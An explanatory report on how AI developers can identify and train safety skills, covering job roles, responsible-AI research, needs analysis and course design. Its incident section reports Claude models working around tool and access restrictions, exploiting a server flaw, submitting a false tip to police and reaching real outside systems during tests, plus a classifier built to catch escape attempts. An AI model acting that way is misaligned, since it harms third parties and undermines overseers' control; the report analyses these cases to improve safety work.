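# Building safety expertise within AI developer organisations

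## What safety expertise is and how companies can build it

Safety expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to foresee, measure, reduce and respond to harm from AI systems. AI developers (companies that train AI models or build products on them) need it when they design, test and release a model, and when something goes wrong afterwards. The harms range from a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions to a model that could help someone plan a biological attack, so the people who do this work come from very different fields. A company can train its existing staff, give them room to teach themselves, or hire people who already have the skills.

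Much of this work is called responsible AI (RAI), which also covers fairness, privacy and transparency. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, dates most technology companies' active interest in RAI to 2018. Jobs in the field followed. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022) identifies seven occupations, based on 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviews with 14 people who held such jobs: two kinds of researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director or executive, and policy analyst. Job titles are a fairly poor guide to daily work, though, so tasks are a more useful starting point for working out which skills a company needs.

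### The kinds of safety work

Safety researchers study how to make models behave as intended and how existing methods fail. For example, OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is for a role on a team that works on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The researcher reviews incidents in which an agent did something harmful or unwanted, and turns them into tests that the company can repeat on later models.

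Other engineers build safeguards into products. Anthropic advertised for a *Software Engineer, Safeguards* to build systems that detect misuse by businesses that connect their own software to its models. Some of these systems act automatically on what they detect, and analysts review the remaining cases by hand.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities begins with a threat model, an account of who could use the system to do harm, what harm they could do, and how. OpenAI's job advert *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes a role that involves writing these accounts for biology, cyberattacks and other areas, then checking with technical colleagues that the company's tests cover the severe risks. OpenAI described one such test in its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Because anyone can download and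 modify OpenAI's gpt-oss model, staff trained a version of it on biological and cyber tasks to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

Security staff protect the models and the systems around them. A typical task is running a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Meta's bounties also cover flaws relevant to catastrophic risk.

Assessing harm to users requires different skills again. OpenAI now tests how its models handle mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot before launch. Its older tests scored a single reply within a fixed dialogue. In the newer ones, the conversation develops in response to what the model says, which is closer to how a vulnerable person would use it. Somebody also has to decide what a good reply would be. In *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, Anthropic advertises for someone to write usage policies on mental health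 and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user.

Governance staff determine who is allowed to make which decisions and what happens in an emergency. They might write an incident response plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

### What specialists must know and what every engineer must know

OpenAI expects its threat modeller to have deep experience in threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking, for instance from security or national security work. The threat modeller also needs a strong grasp of research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) and of how AI models are tested. OpenAI wants a technical lead in safety research to have a strong record of practical safety research and experience leading large projects.

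Other specialist posts are open to newcomers. The agent safety advertisement tells applicants that they need no prior safety experience, provided that they are strong in machine learning engineering or quantitative research. Anthropic wants its safeguards engineer to have five to ten years or more in software, preferably spent on spam, fraud or abuse. So a safety specialist may be someone with years in the subject, or someone with a deep skill from a neighbouring field who learns the safety part on the job. (Advertisements show what employers ask for, of course, which may differ from what the work turns out to require.)

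An engineer whose main work isn't safety needs much less expertise. A sensible minimum would be to recognise when a piece of work could hurt someone, and to know which checks the company requires before release and whom to tell when a result looks wrong. Engineers who use standard safety tools also need to avoid common misunderstandings. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which participants tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting sex from its data. Any engineer who handles such data should know that this often fails, because other columns carry much of the same information. Choosing between two conflicting fairness measures is harder, and engineers can reasonably leave it to a specialist.

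### How many people do the work

The leading companies do not publish how many safety staff they have. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March Bloomberg Opinion column, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to provide figures. Olson then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, a little over 3% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

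The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai used broad criteria that included bug bounty participants, safety fellows on temporary contracts and people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff". But it could not find people whose safety work leaves no public trace, and Olson concedes that it probably missed some relevant staff at each firm.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the figure was too low, but again declined to supply a better one. Anthropic said that safety was embedded across all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that Glass.ai's count of 119 people there "materially understates" how many work on reducing risk. OpenAI pointed to large and growing teams, and Google DeepMind to an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond.

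The objection is plausible, since plenty of engineers must spend part of their week on safeguards without "safety" in their title, but outsiders cannot check it. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list their technical safety teams with approximate staff numbers, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but not the sizes.

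A narrower definition gives much smaller totals. In its table of technical safety organisations, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 30 full-time-equivalent staff at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These counts reveal little about whether a company has enough expertise. If the companies are right that safety work is spread across many teams, much of it is done by people who never trained for it, so what they know matters.

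### Awareness, knowledge and attitude

The broadest evidence on what they know is the review by Deng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Los Angeles. They distinguish three things that are easy to run together:

- **Awareness** is a practitioner's recognition that RAI exists, is important and is relevant to the organisation, whether or not it is part of that person's job.
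- **Knowledge** is the concrete skill and training that a person needs to deal with RAI problems in practice.
- **Attitude** is how far practitioners and organisations value RAI when it competes with other priorities, such as speed to market or a model's accuracy.

An engineer may know that a chatbot can harm a distressed teenager but not know how to test for it. A course could help with that. It would probably do little for an engineer who knows how to run the test but skips it to meet a launch deadline.

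For their review, Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 in which researchers had interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people who build AI in industry. They started from 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases by keyword. They also searched wider collections such as PubMed and Web of Science, where they looked at only the first 300 results for each query. Then they followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new. They excluded papers that only present a tool, and studies confined to academics or the public sector. Two of them annotated the papers, and the whole team helped sort the annotations into themes.

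Studies suggest that awareness of responsible AI (RAI) has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not considered fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, even people without RAI duties could usually explain why it mattered. The trend is hard to measure because most of these comparisons are between different groups of participants, recruited in different ways. Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Their accounts are self-reported, but they are better evidence of a change than most of the other comparisons.

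More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people whose job includes responsible AI often lack the expertise or training to do it well. Practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand how the toolkits' measures differed. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many ran every measure a toolkit offered without knowing what each one meant, then picked among the results to argue that their model was fair. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model.

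Some of the gaps are in communication between professions. Engineers had trouble explaining the results of a fairness audit to managers and designers, while staff from law, ethics and design had trouble turning principles into instructions that an engineer could follow. Generative AI has made the problem worse, because staff struggle to describe what a fair output would be when a system can produce almost any text or image.

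The kinds of studies available limit what one can conclude from this. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which 106 of the papers used, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys, with a mean of 201 respondents and very wide variation, and 26 used workshops of about a dozen people (some papers combined methods). Three observed people at work, a method called contextual inquiry. Interviews are a good way to learn how a gap shows itself and what people blame for it, but a poor way to learn how common it is. The figure of 120 counts papers, so it does not estimate the share of workers who lack training. Only two papers ran controlled experiments, so there is also very little evidence on whether any particular remedy works.

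The studies also cover the industry unevenly. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most concern older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Someone who designs biological risk tests at one of these frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, may have had different preparation from a fairness analyst at a bank. The finding about missing training is therefore strong for RAI work in general, but more of a reasonable guess for dangerous-capability testing.

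### Three ways to decide what staff learn

A company that wants to close such gaps through training has to decide what to teach, and it can base that decision on different things. The labels needs-led, process-led and learner-led describe three approaches and do not come from any established theory.

In a needs-led approach, a company chooses training content to fill a skill gap it has identified. The Open University's *Workplace learning with coaching and mentoring* presents this as the traditional view of workplace learning, in which an organisation compares the capabilities it has with those it wants (a training needs analysis), designs and delivers training to match, and evaluates the result. *Useful Learning Experiences* (2026), a study of corporate training in Brazilian software engineering, reduces the analysis to three questions: where to train, what to teach and whom to train. For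 example, if nobody on a product team could interpret the fairness measures the team reports, the company would teach only that team to interpret them.

In a process-led approach, the procedures staff must carry out determine what they learn and when. For example, people on an emergency duty roster must know the response plan before their first shift, even if they have other gaps in their knowledge. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. The content of such a drill comes directly from the response plan.

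In a learner-led approach, staff decide what they learn, from whom and how. *Generative AI in Training and Coaching* (2025) includes a small example from outside AI developers, in its interviews with trainers and coaches. One interviewee had been offered several internal courses on generative AI and thought none of them were good. Others had learned what they needed by experimenting, following online tutorials and talking to peers.

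The nearest published distinction comes from higher education. *Influences on Faculty Uptake from a Faculty Learning Community* (2020) draws on Henderson, Beach and Finkelstein's analysis of 191 articles. They distinguished programmes in which leaders teach ideas fixed in advance from programmes in which participants' needs determine the content. The second kind is close to learner-led training. The first could be needs-led or process-led, since in both, someone other than the learner usually chooses the content.

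Real programmes combine all three. Deng and colleagues recommend recurring training tailored to each role, along with RAI checks in engineers' existing product reviews and launch gates (checks that a product must pass before release). They also cite research on mentoring and peer support, through which practitioners gain much of their RAI knowledge on the job. OpenAI expects its misalignment researchers to mentor engineers and other researchers as part of their job, and to work with legal and policy teams on bringing their findings into product safeguards and governance.

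Instead of training people, a company can also recruit those who already have the skills, or try them out first through a fellowship, which is a paid, fixed-term research placement under a mentor. The right choice depends partly on the post. For example, OpenAI is willing to hire an agent safety researcher with no background in safety, but it wants a threat modeller who already knows the risks.

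## How a company finds out which safety skills its staff lack

Before a company can choose between training and hiring, it has to know what its present staff cannot do. The usual method is the training needs analysis that The Open University outlines. For safety work at an AI developer, the analysis can run in six steps:

1. List the hazards of the company's products and the commitments it has made about them.
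2. Work out which tasks someone must do to control those hazards and keep those commitments.
3. State the skill that each task requires, and at what level.
4. Measure what the people who do each task can do now.
5. Compare the two.
6. Ask why each shortfall exists.

A company needs to do more than step 5 before it books a course, because training closes only gaps in skill. People can do a task badly even when they know how, because they lack the time, tools or authority to do it well, or because they see no reason to bother.

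### From hazards to tasks

A company might build an AI agent for online shops that answers customers, issues refunds and edits customer records. The agent could pay refunds to fraudsters, reveal one customer's address to another, or delete records by mistake. The company might also have promised to tell the shops about any data leak within 24 hours. That promise belongs on the list with these risks, because somebody must be able to decide, at any hour, whether an odd log entry counts as a leak.

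The second step needs a method for working out what to do about the listed hazards. One option is bow-tie analysis, which other safety-critical industries already use. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) used it in interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, each from a different product team. Each developer took one risk their team had tried to reduce and put it in the middle of a diagram. They then added possible causes, such as a failing tool or unexpected user behaviour, and preventive controls to stop those causes. Finally, they added possible consequences and protective controls to limit the damage.

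For the shop agent, the risk in the middle might be that it deletes customer records. A cause could be an ambiguous request from a shop, and a preventive control could be a rule that the agent asks a human before deleting anything. A consequence would be lost orders, and a protective control would be a backup. The IBM developers had built both kinds of control. One had made an agent ask for confirmation before a deletion, and another had designed the agent's actions so that staff could undo them.

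The controls then create tasks for staff, who have to decide which actions need confirmation, test whether the agent can get round the rule, and practise restoring the records.

The method's weak point is that a hazard nobody filling in the diagram thinks of will get no controls and no training. The IBM developers readily named risks that would stop their product working. They said much less about job losses or the privacy of end users, although Lee and colleagues cite a survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries that found both among the public's top concerns about AI. The developers may well have known about these harms, but nothing in their ordinary work prompted them to bring them up. The shop company would therefore do well to invite a lawyer and someone from customer support.

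### From tasks to skills

The third step would be easier with a standard list of safety roles and skills. Rismani and Moon tried to provide one for responsible AI in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*. Their ontology is a structured list of occupations with the responsibilities, skills, knowledge, attitudes and qualifications for each. The US government's database of 923 occupations had not helped much, because when they searched it for terms such as "ethics" and "machine learning" they found little beyond data scientists, database architects and information security analysts.

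The 79 postings came largely from three job sites and from mailing lists. The largest group, with 24 postings, was for technical researchers. Another 14 were for researchers in law, philosophy or social science, who assess a system's effects and translate between research, product and legal teams. The eight engineering posts involved building tools that test models for problems such as bias, and called for programming, machine learning and some knowledge of how to manage a system's safety over its life. The ten data science posts involved testing models for fairness and interpreting regulations and standards.

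This is a useful template, but a company should be careful about copying its contents. None of the 14 people interviewed was an engineer or a data scientist, so the skills listed for those jobs come entirely from job postings. Where the study has both interviews and postings, they sometimes conflict. Most postings for managers that mentioned a degree asked for a technical one. But most of the five managers interviewed had studied non-technical subjects such as philosophy or media studies, and had learned about AI ethics by reading and talking to others in the field. A company that used the postings as its standard would have found a skill gap in people already doing the job.

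The ontology is also out of date. Its most recent job postings are from March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Rismani and Moon expected others to revise the list as the roles changed.

So a company has to write most of its own requirements, and it should write them in a form that somebody can check. "Understands agent security" is hard to measure. "Can find out whether an agent in a new test environment is able to reach the internet, and close the route if it is" is much easier. The shop company might then use a simple scale for each task:

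- **0:** does not recognise the problem.
- **1:** recognises it and knows whom to tell.
- **2:** can do the task with help.
- **3:** can do it alone.
- **4:** can design a better way of doing it.

The engineers who test the agent before release would need a 3 for checking test environments. Most product engineers would need only a 1.

### Measuring what staff can do

The easiest way to find out which skills staff already have is to ask them to rate themselves. The Australian Government's *Understanding team training needs (activity)*, a guide for managers whose teams use AI, starts with an informal check-in, where a manager or an experienced colleague admits to their own uncertainties first. Later the manager runs short surveys, using the same questions each time so that the answers are comparable. Self-ratings are good for finding people who want help but poor for finding people who need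 help and don't know it, because they mostly measure confidence. Some of the practitioners described earlier ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, and they could easily have rated themselves as competent. The guide sensibly has leaders, rather than individuals, define what each role requires.

Managers see a person's work over months, including whether the person still does safety checks when a deadline is close. But managers can only rate skills they understand, and in a new field most of them may not understand the skills well enough. One IBM developer complained that few senior people were available because so few had built agents.

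Work samples are more direct. The shop company could give each evaluation engineer a test environment with several planted faults, one of them an open route to the internet, and see how many they find in two hours. An expert has to write and mark the exercise, and it covers only the tasks someone chose to include. It also shows what people do when they know they are being tested, which may be better than their usual work. Comparing the two can still be useful, because if an engineer finds every fault in the exercise but misses the same faults at work, the problem probably isn't skill.

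An outside auditor can notice things that staff have stopped seeing, and can compare the company with others. But auditors depend on what the company shows them, and they tend to examine systems and documents more than what particular people can do. Their own competence is also uncertain, since Rismani and Moon noted that AI auditing had developed without settled training or certification.

Anonymous surveys reach all staff and can cover things a skills test would not reveal, such as whether people have time for safety checks or feel able to delay a launch. They miss anything staff are unaware of, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Hiring managers' complaints about scarce skills also offer some evidence, but more about the job market than about current staff.

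It would be sensible for most companies to use work samples to test staff who do the few tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm, and an anonymous survey for everyone else. This suggestion is based on how the methods work, not on trials that compared them on safety staff.

### What executives say about their companies

One large survey illustrates how much results depend on who answers. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,000 organisations conducted in February and March 2024. All had annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more, and developed, sold or used AI. The respondents were senior executives with some knowledge of their company's decisions on responsible AI. The survey aimed to place each company on a maturity model, a scale from no responsible AI practices to comprehensive ones.

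One question concerned training. Executives chose between five descriptions of what their company offered:

1. no official training
2. ad hoc training within particular projects
3. high-level training for people with responsible AI duties
4. one-time training tailored to each role
5. ongoing training tailored to each role

Reuel and colleagues concluded that ongoing training was limited, even though 72% of companies expected employees and end users to play a pivotal part in spotting and reducing risks. The survey question about training only covers what companies offer, so a company could choose the top answer even if its staff learned nothing.

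Another question was whether the company had enough talent in five areas. About 20% of companies reported too few people in each of four areas: governance, law and compliance, technical risk mitigation, and AI-specific cybersecurity. The figure was 32% for human-centred design, which means designing a system around the people who will use it. Reuel and colleagues present these as current shortages, but the question was whether the company had sufficient skills for the next two years, so some executives may have been thinking about people they planned to hire.

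The other answers make the talent figures look optimistic. Reuel and colleagues also listed specific safeguards, such as adversarial testing, and scored each company on how many it had fully introduced for the risks it considered relevant. The average score was around 35 out of 100, even though about four companies in five believed they had enough people with technical risk skills. Executives may overrate their staff, or the staff may be capable but something else is stopping them. A yes-or-no question to one executive cannot show which is true, and Reuel and colleagues warn that respondents may have wanted their company to look good.

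### Reading an incident

Incidents are tempting evidence because they come from real work. They show that something went wrong, but the cause usually takes more digging.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is a good test case. It describes four types of behaviour by Claude, the company's AI model:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
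- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

The best-documented case involved the Philadelphia police. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages in July when it submitted a false tip from a supposed witness on a page about an unsolved homicide. The police department flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic learned of the incident on 28 September, more than two months later.

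An analyst would start with the controls that should have prevented this. The model's instructions prohibited steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The website was live, so a mistake could reach real people, and nobody noticed for ten weeks.

The person who wrote the instructions may have needed a course in threat modelling, but other explanations fit just as well. The writer could have copied an older set of instructions in a hurry, or assumed that a colleague had blocked forms by other means. Perhaps nobody had the job of reading the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. That explains the model's behaviour but is not evidence that staff lacked a skill.

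If an employee writes instructions that fail to rule out submitting forms, the company could interview the employee to find out why. It could also give several colleagues the same brief and check whether their instructions rule it out. If nearly all of them do, the omission was more likely due to haste or a lack of review. If hardly any do, the company has found a skill that its staff lack and that is worth teaching.

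In response to the October findings, Anthropic extended an existing ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. This removes most of the hazard without requiring staff to learn anything, and such a fix is often better than training.

Some more serious incidents earlier in the year had a different cause. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two organisations can both employ people who know how to check the connection and still miss the problem if each thinks the other has checked, so they need to agree on who does it.

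The remedies in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* are also technical. The company built a classifier, an automated filter that detects when a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched its recent evaluations and found other misconfigured environments that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. Repeated misconfigurations would be a good reason to give the people who set up these environments a work-sample test. They would not by themselves show that those people lack skill, since confusing tools can cause skilled people to make mistakes too.

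The number of incidents is a poor guide to the size of a problem, because it depends on how hard anyone looks. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then added a fourth, from January. The first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

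### Is the shortfall one of skill?

A rough test for the last step is to ask whether the person could do the task properly with a free day, the right tools and their manager's full support. If so, a course probably won't help them.

The IBM interviews suggest that the answer will often be yes, at least for people who build agents. Lee and colleagues sorted the developers' comments using a framework from research on why people do or don't follow good security practice. It has three categories: awareness of risks, motivation to deal with them, and ability to do so. The table lists the main barriers and how many of the 35 developers raised each. The remedies in the last column are inferences from the barriers, and the study did not test them.

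| Heading | What developers described | Developers (of 35) | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Too little established guidance or expertise to learn from | 9 | Training, mentors, written guidance |
| Awareness | Hype that obscured what agents can do and which risks matter | 8 | Partly training |
| Motivation | Extra engineering work to build and maintain safeguards | 22 | More time or staff |
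| Motivation | Risks that seemed to belong to another team | 15 | Clear ownership |
| Motivation | Safeguards that made the agent less useful | 12 | A decision by management |
| Motivation | Competing business priorities | 10 | A decision by management |
| Motivation | Time pressure | 9 | More time |
| Ability | Safeguards that were themselves unreliable | 17 | Research, better tools |
| Ability | No mature safeguards to use | 13 | Research, better tools |
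| Ability | No good way to assess the risk | 10 | Research, better tests |

Training is an obvious remedy only for the problem in the first row. One developer in that group had been left to learn alone with "zero resources available", which a company could fix fairly cheaply. The most common complaint was about workload.

An analyst is most likely to misread the barriers under "ability", because many of the developers were describing unsolved problems that can look like skill gaps. For example, a common safeguard is to have a second AI model check the first one's work, but one developer called this "another point of failure" because the checker can also be wrong in unpredictable ways. A developer working on a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct. Training can't fix these problems, because there is no method to teach yet. A company can instead fund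 research or make the product less ambitious. Many of the developers had done the latter, including fifteen who had restricted their agents to more predictable actions or responses.

These numbers count only the people who brought a subject up, so the true number affected could be higher. All the participants worked at one company and had already dealt with risks in their own products, so they probably knew more than the average developer. A less experienced sample might have shown larger gaps in skill. The researchers also relied on what developers reported, so they would have missed anything the developers didn't realise they were doing badly.

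Even where staff do lack a skill, organisational barriers matter, because whether people use what they learn on a course depends partly on their motivation and authority.

### Deciding which gap to close first

Once a company has set aside the shortfalls that training can't fix, it will probably still have more gaps than it can afford to close. A simple way to rank them is to multiply three numbers:

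priority = people × gap × consequence weight

"People" is the number of staff who need the skill. "Gap" is the level they need minus their current average level. The consequence weight reflects how bad a mistake in the task would be. Here it ranges from 1 for a nuisance to 3 for severe or lasting harm.

The shop company's eight evaluation engineers need a score of 3 for checking test environments but average 1.5 on a work sample, a gap of 1.5. Its forty product engineers need a 1 for recognising a possible data leak and knowing whom to tell but average 0.5, a gap of 0.5. The company gives the evaluation engineers a weight of 3, because a faulty test could let a dangerous agent through to every shop, and the product engineers a weight of 1.

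| Group | People | Gap | Weight | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | 8 | 1.5 | 3 | 36 |
| Product engineers | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Evaluation engineers, if the weight is 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 12 |

On these figures, the evaluation engineers come first. A manager might object that a missed fault would only be a nuisance, because refunds are capped at a small sum and staff can restore any deleted record. With a weight of 1, the evaluation engineers' score falls to 12 and the product engineers move ahead, although nobody's skills have changed. The order reverses if the weight is below about 1.7, and reasonable people could easily disagree by that much.

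The ranking also depends on how accurately the gaps are measured. If a better test showed that the product engineers' gap was 1 rather than 0.5, their score would double to 40 and they would come first even with the original weights.

The formula also undervalues small groups. Suppose one person is in charge of emergencies and doesn't know how to run the response plan. Any sensible company would train that person within a week, yet even with a gap of 3 and a weight of 3, they score only 9, well below the forty product engineers. So it helps to deal separately with posts where one person's failure could be disastrous.

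The calculation is still worth doing for everything else, mainly because people have to state their assumptions to do it. A company can make the result harder to manipulate by agreeing on the weights before anyone sees the scores, preferably with people who don't run the teams concerned.

### Repeating the analysis

A needs analysis goes out of date when the product changes. Airbus repeats a version of the exercise every year, according to Skills England's *Supporting case studies*, a collection of accounts from organisations that have trained staff in AI. The case comes from outside AI development and concerns using AI in general, including responsible use.

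Each year an internal academy updates a strategy that lists the digital and data skills the business most needs. Line managers and human resources staff use it when deciding whom to recruit, move or train. The company also includes AI skills in its general framework of job requirements, and employees can add one, such as "Generative AI Essentials", to their role without changing job title. Assessments against that framework identify skill gaps and link them to courses. About 2,000 employees, roughly 3% of the workforce, have completed the longer programmes for data analysts and data scientists.

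Airbus preferred to build these skills internally because much of its data was in old systems that only people with long experience of the company could interpret. The same argument could apply to an AI developer that built all its test environments and monitoring tools in-house.

But a year is probably too long for an AI developer to wait. Some of the IBM developers said products or models changed faster than their teams could evaluate new safeguards. A company in that position could keep the yearly review for budgets and hiring, and repeat the relevant part of the analysis whenever it launches a new kind of product or has a serious incident.

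The Airbus account is self-reported. Skills England interviewed the company and checked the text with it, but did not audit the results. The account also leaves out whether the assessments rely on self-ratings, managers' opinions or tests. The case is therefore more useful as a model for linking skills to staffing decisions than as a guide to measuring skills.

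## Training designed to close an identified skill gap

A needs analysis produces a list of things that particular people cannot yet do. In needs-led training, a company builds a course around an item on that list.

Suppose the company with the online shop agent now also wants the agent to order stock from suppliers. Its evaluation engineers have only tested agents that answer customers and pay small refunds. A work sample shows that most of them cannot write a good test plan for an agent that spends larger sums. They had plenty of time and their manager's support, so the gap is in skill and a course could help.

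### Building the course

The company can design the course in five steps:

1. Turn the gap into an objective that someone can observe.
2. Choose practice that resembles the task.
3. Teach.
4. Test people on a case they have not seen.
5. Check their work some months later.

Like the skill requirements in the needs analysis, the objective has to be something that somebody can check, so it should name the task, the conditions and the standard. For example, an engineer who gets a two-page description of an unfamiliar agent that can spend money should be able to write a test plan alone in two hours. The plan should cover at least five of the six serious failures that experienced colleagues have listed for that agent, and state which test results would stop the release. For the stock agent, the six might be:

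- paying a fake invoice
- ordering twice because the first confirmation arrived late
- splitting a large purchase to stay below an approval limit
- obeying an instruction hidden in a supplier's email
- ordering 500 boxes when the shop needs 500 items
- carrying on after the budget has run out

The objective then guides the choice of exercises. Writing a test plan mostly means imagining failures and deciding which matter most, so engineers need to practise on incomplete product descriptions, with too little time to test everything. A multiple-choice quiz about fraud would be easier to mark, but it would only teach them to recognise failures that someone else had thought of.

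The Association for Talent Development's *Science of Learning 101* defines effective training as a combination of instruction, demonstration, practice and timely feedback. In this course, the trainer could spend twenty minutes explaining how an agent can lose money, then write a plan for the old refund agent, thinking aloud for the group. Each engineer would then write a plan for a travel-booking agent and learn that same afternoon which failures they had missed.

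The final test should use another new kind of system, such as an agent that buys advertising. Engineers who have learned a method will ask where money can leave the system, who can influence the agent's decision and what would stop a bad payment. If they have only memorised the six failures, they will look for fake invoices and may not notice that the agent could spend all night paying for clicks from bots.

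To know whether the course made a difference, the company also needs a score from before it, on another case of similar difficulty, and some idea of what would have happened without it. It could draw lots so that four of its eight evaluation engineers take the course now and the other four a month later. All eight would take both tests before the second group starts. Suppose the trained engineers go from finding two failures to finding five, while those still waiting go from two to three:

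effect of the course = (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 failures

The waiting group's extra failure probably came from taking a test twice, or from something they picked up at work. With only four people in each group, luck could easily produce a small difference, so the company should take only a large difference seriously.

The last step is to check whether people use the skill in their jobs. In a review of research on this question, Baldwin (1988) counts training as transferred only if people apply what they learned on the job and keep doing so. Three months after the course, a senior colleague could mark the engineers' next few real test plans by the same standard. If someone did well on the advertising agent but writes thin plans at work, more teaching is unlikely to help.

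### Choosing cases that fit the work

Outsiders who write courses for AI developers may not know enough about the work to imitate it. In *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners*, Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues (2025) at New York University describe this difficulty in workshops they developed with Meta between autumn 2021 and spring 2023. Meta's responsible AI team started the collaboration.

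A trial in winter 2022 consisted of four one-hour sessions, mostly lectures with some discussion. About 20 people came to the first session and far fewer to the last. Participants liked the examples and discussions best and asked for more cases close to their daily work. Meta suggested fewer sessions, partly to take up less staff time.

Meta also encouraged the researchers to choose cases directly relevant to the company. But the researchers had no access to internal information about its products, and they wanted to publish the material so that others could use it. They chose two subjects that resembled Meta's business, with plenty of public information available: the delivery of housing adverts, which can discriminate against disadvantaged groups, and the automated removal of toxic comments.

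The researchers ran the new version twice in early spring 2023, with two sessions of two hours each time. The 38 participants who answered the opening survey included 12 engineers or research scientists, 10 designers, 9 project managers, 4 legal or policy advisers and 3 content or media specialists. More than 44% had never worked with responsible AI concepts.

Participants spent half the time in small groups with a moderator. They filled in a grid showing whom the system affected, how each group could gain or lose, where their interests conflicted and what the company could do about it. Some groups had a handout that presented the system favourably, while others had a critical one. At the end, participants wrote their own cases on subjects such as insurance claims and self-driving cars.

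That last exercise was close to a test on an unseen case. The researchers noticed that people used more of the concepts and identified conflicts sooner than at the start, but did not report scores for the cases.

A company that writes its own course can avoid the problem with access. The shop company could build exercises from its own near misses, with customers' details removed. It would still have to allow enough time to work out remedies, which is the difficult part. For example, an engineer who has listed everyone a stock-ordering agent might harm still has to decide what to test. Meta's participants consistently said they had too little time to explore remedies in depth.

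### From spotting a problem to choosing a remedy

The move from problem to remedy is the main subject of a framework by Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*. They work at CEA-Saclay, a French research centre, and designed it partly in response to a survey in which practitioners had particular trouble turning ethical requirements into design measures. The framework therefore starts from a skill gap, but one reported across a field, not one found in a particular company. It covers four competencies:

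1. identifying what in a system raises an ethical concern
2. working out which general requirement the concern falls under, such as privacy or human oversight
3. choosing practical measures and putting them in order of priority
4. recognising where two requirements conflict, and justifying the trade-off

Trainees get a checklist of questions for finding problems and a portfolio of possible measures. Both follow the seven requirements in the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. A session lasts three hours. After half an hour of theory, trainees spend 90 minutes on an exercise in groups of up to seven, then compare answers with the other groups.

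One exercise for engineers has two scenarios about self-driving taxis. In one, a taxi blocks an ambulance. In the other, a passenger at an airport cannot open the boot because the app's release request has failed, and the taxi drives off with a suitcase containing the passenger's medication. The company records the suitcase as lost property, and the passenger gets it back two days later. Trainees may choose up to eight measures to improve the taxi service, and must say which of them would also help in the ambulance scenario.

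The limit of eight exists because trainees often wanted to adopt dozens of measures. The same limit would suit the test-plan course. If engineers may run only eight tests on the stock agent, they have to decide whether a duplicate order is worse than a fake invoice, and defend the choice.

Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in eleven sessions with 432 participants between April and October 2026. Of these, 298 were students, and most of the others were members of research ethics committees, experts who review projects for the European Commission, or policymakers. Only one session, with 15 people in Serbia, was for AI researchers and engineers.

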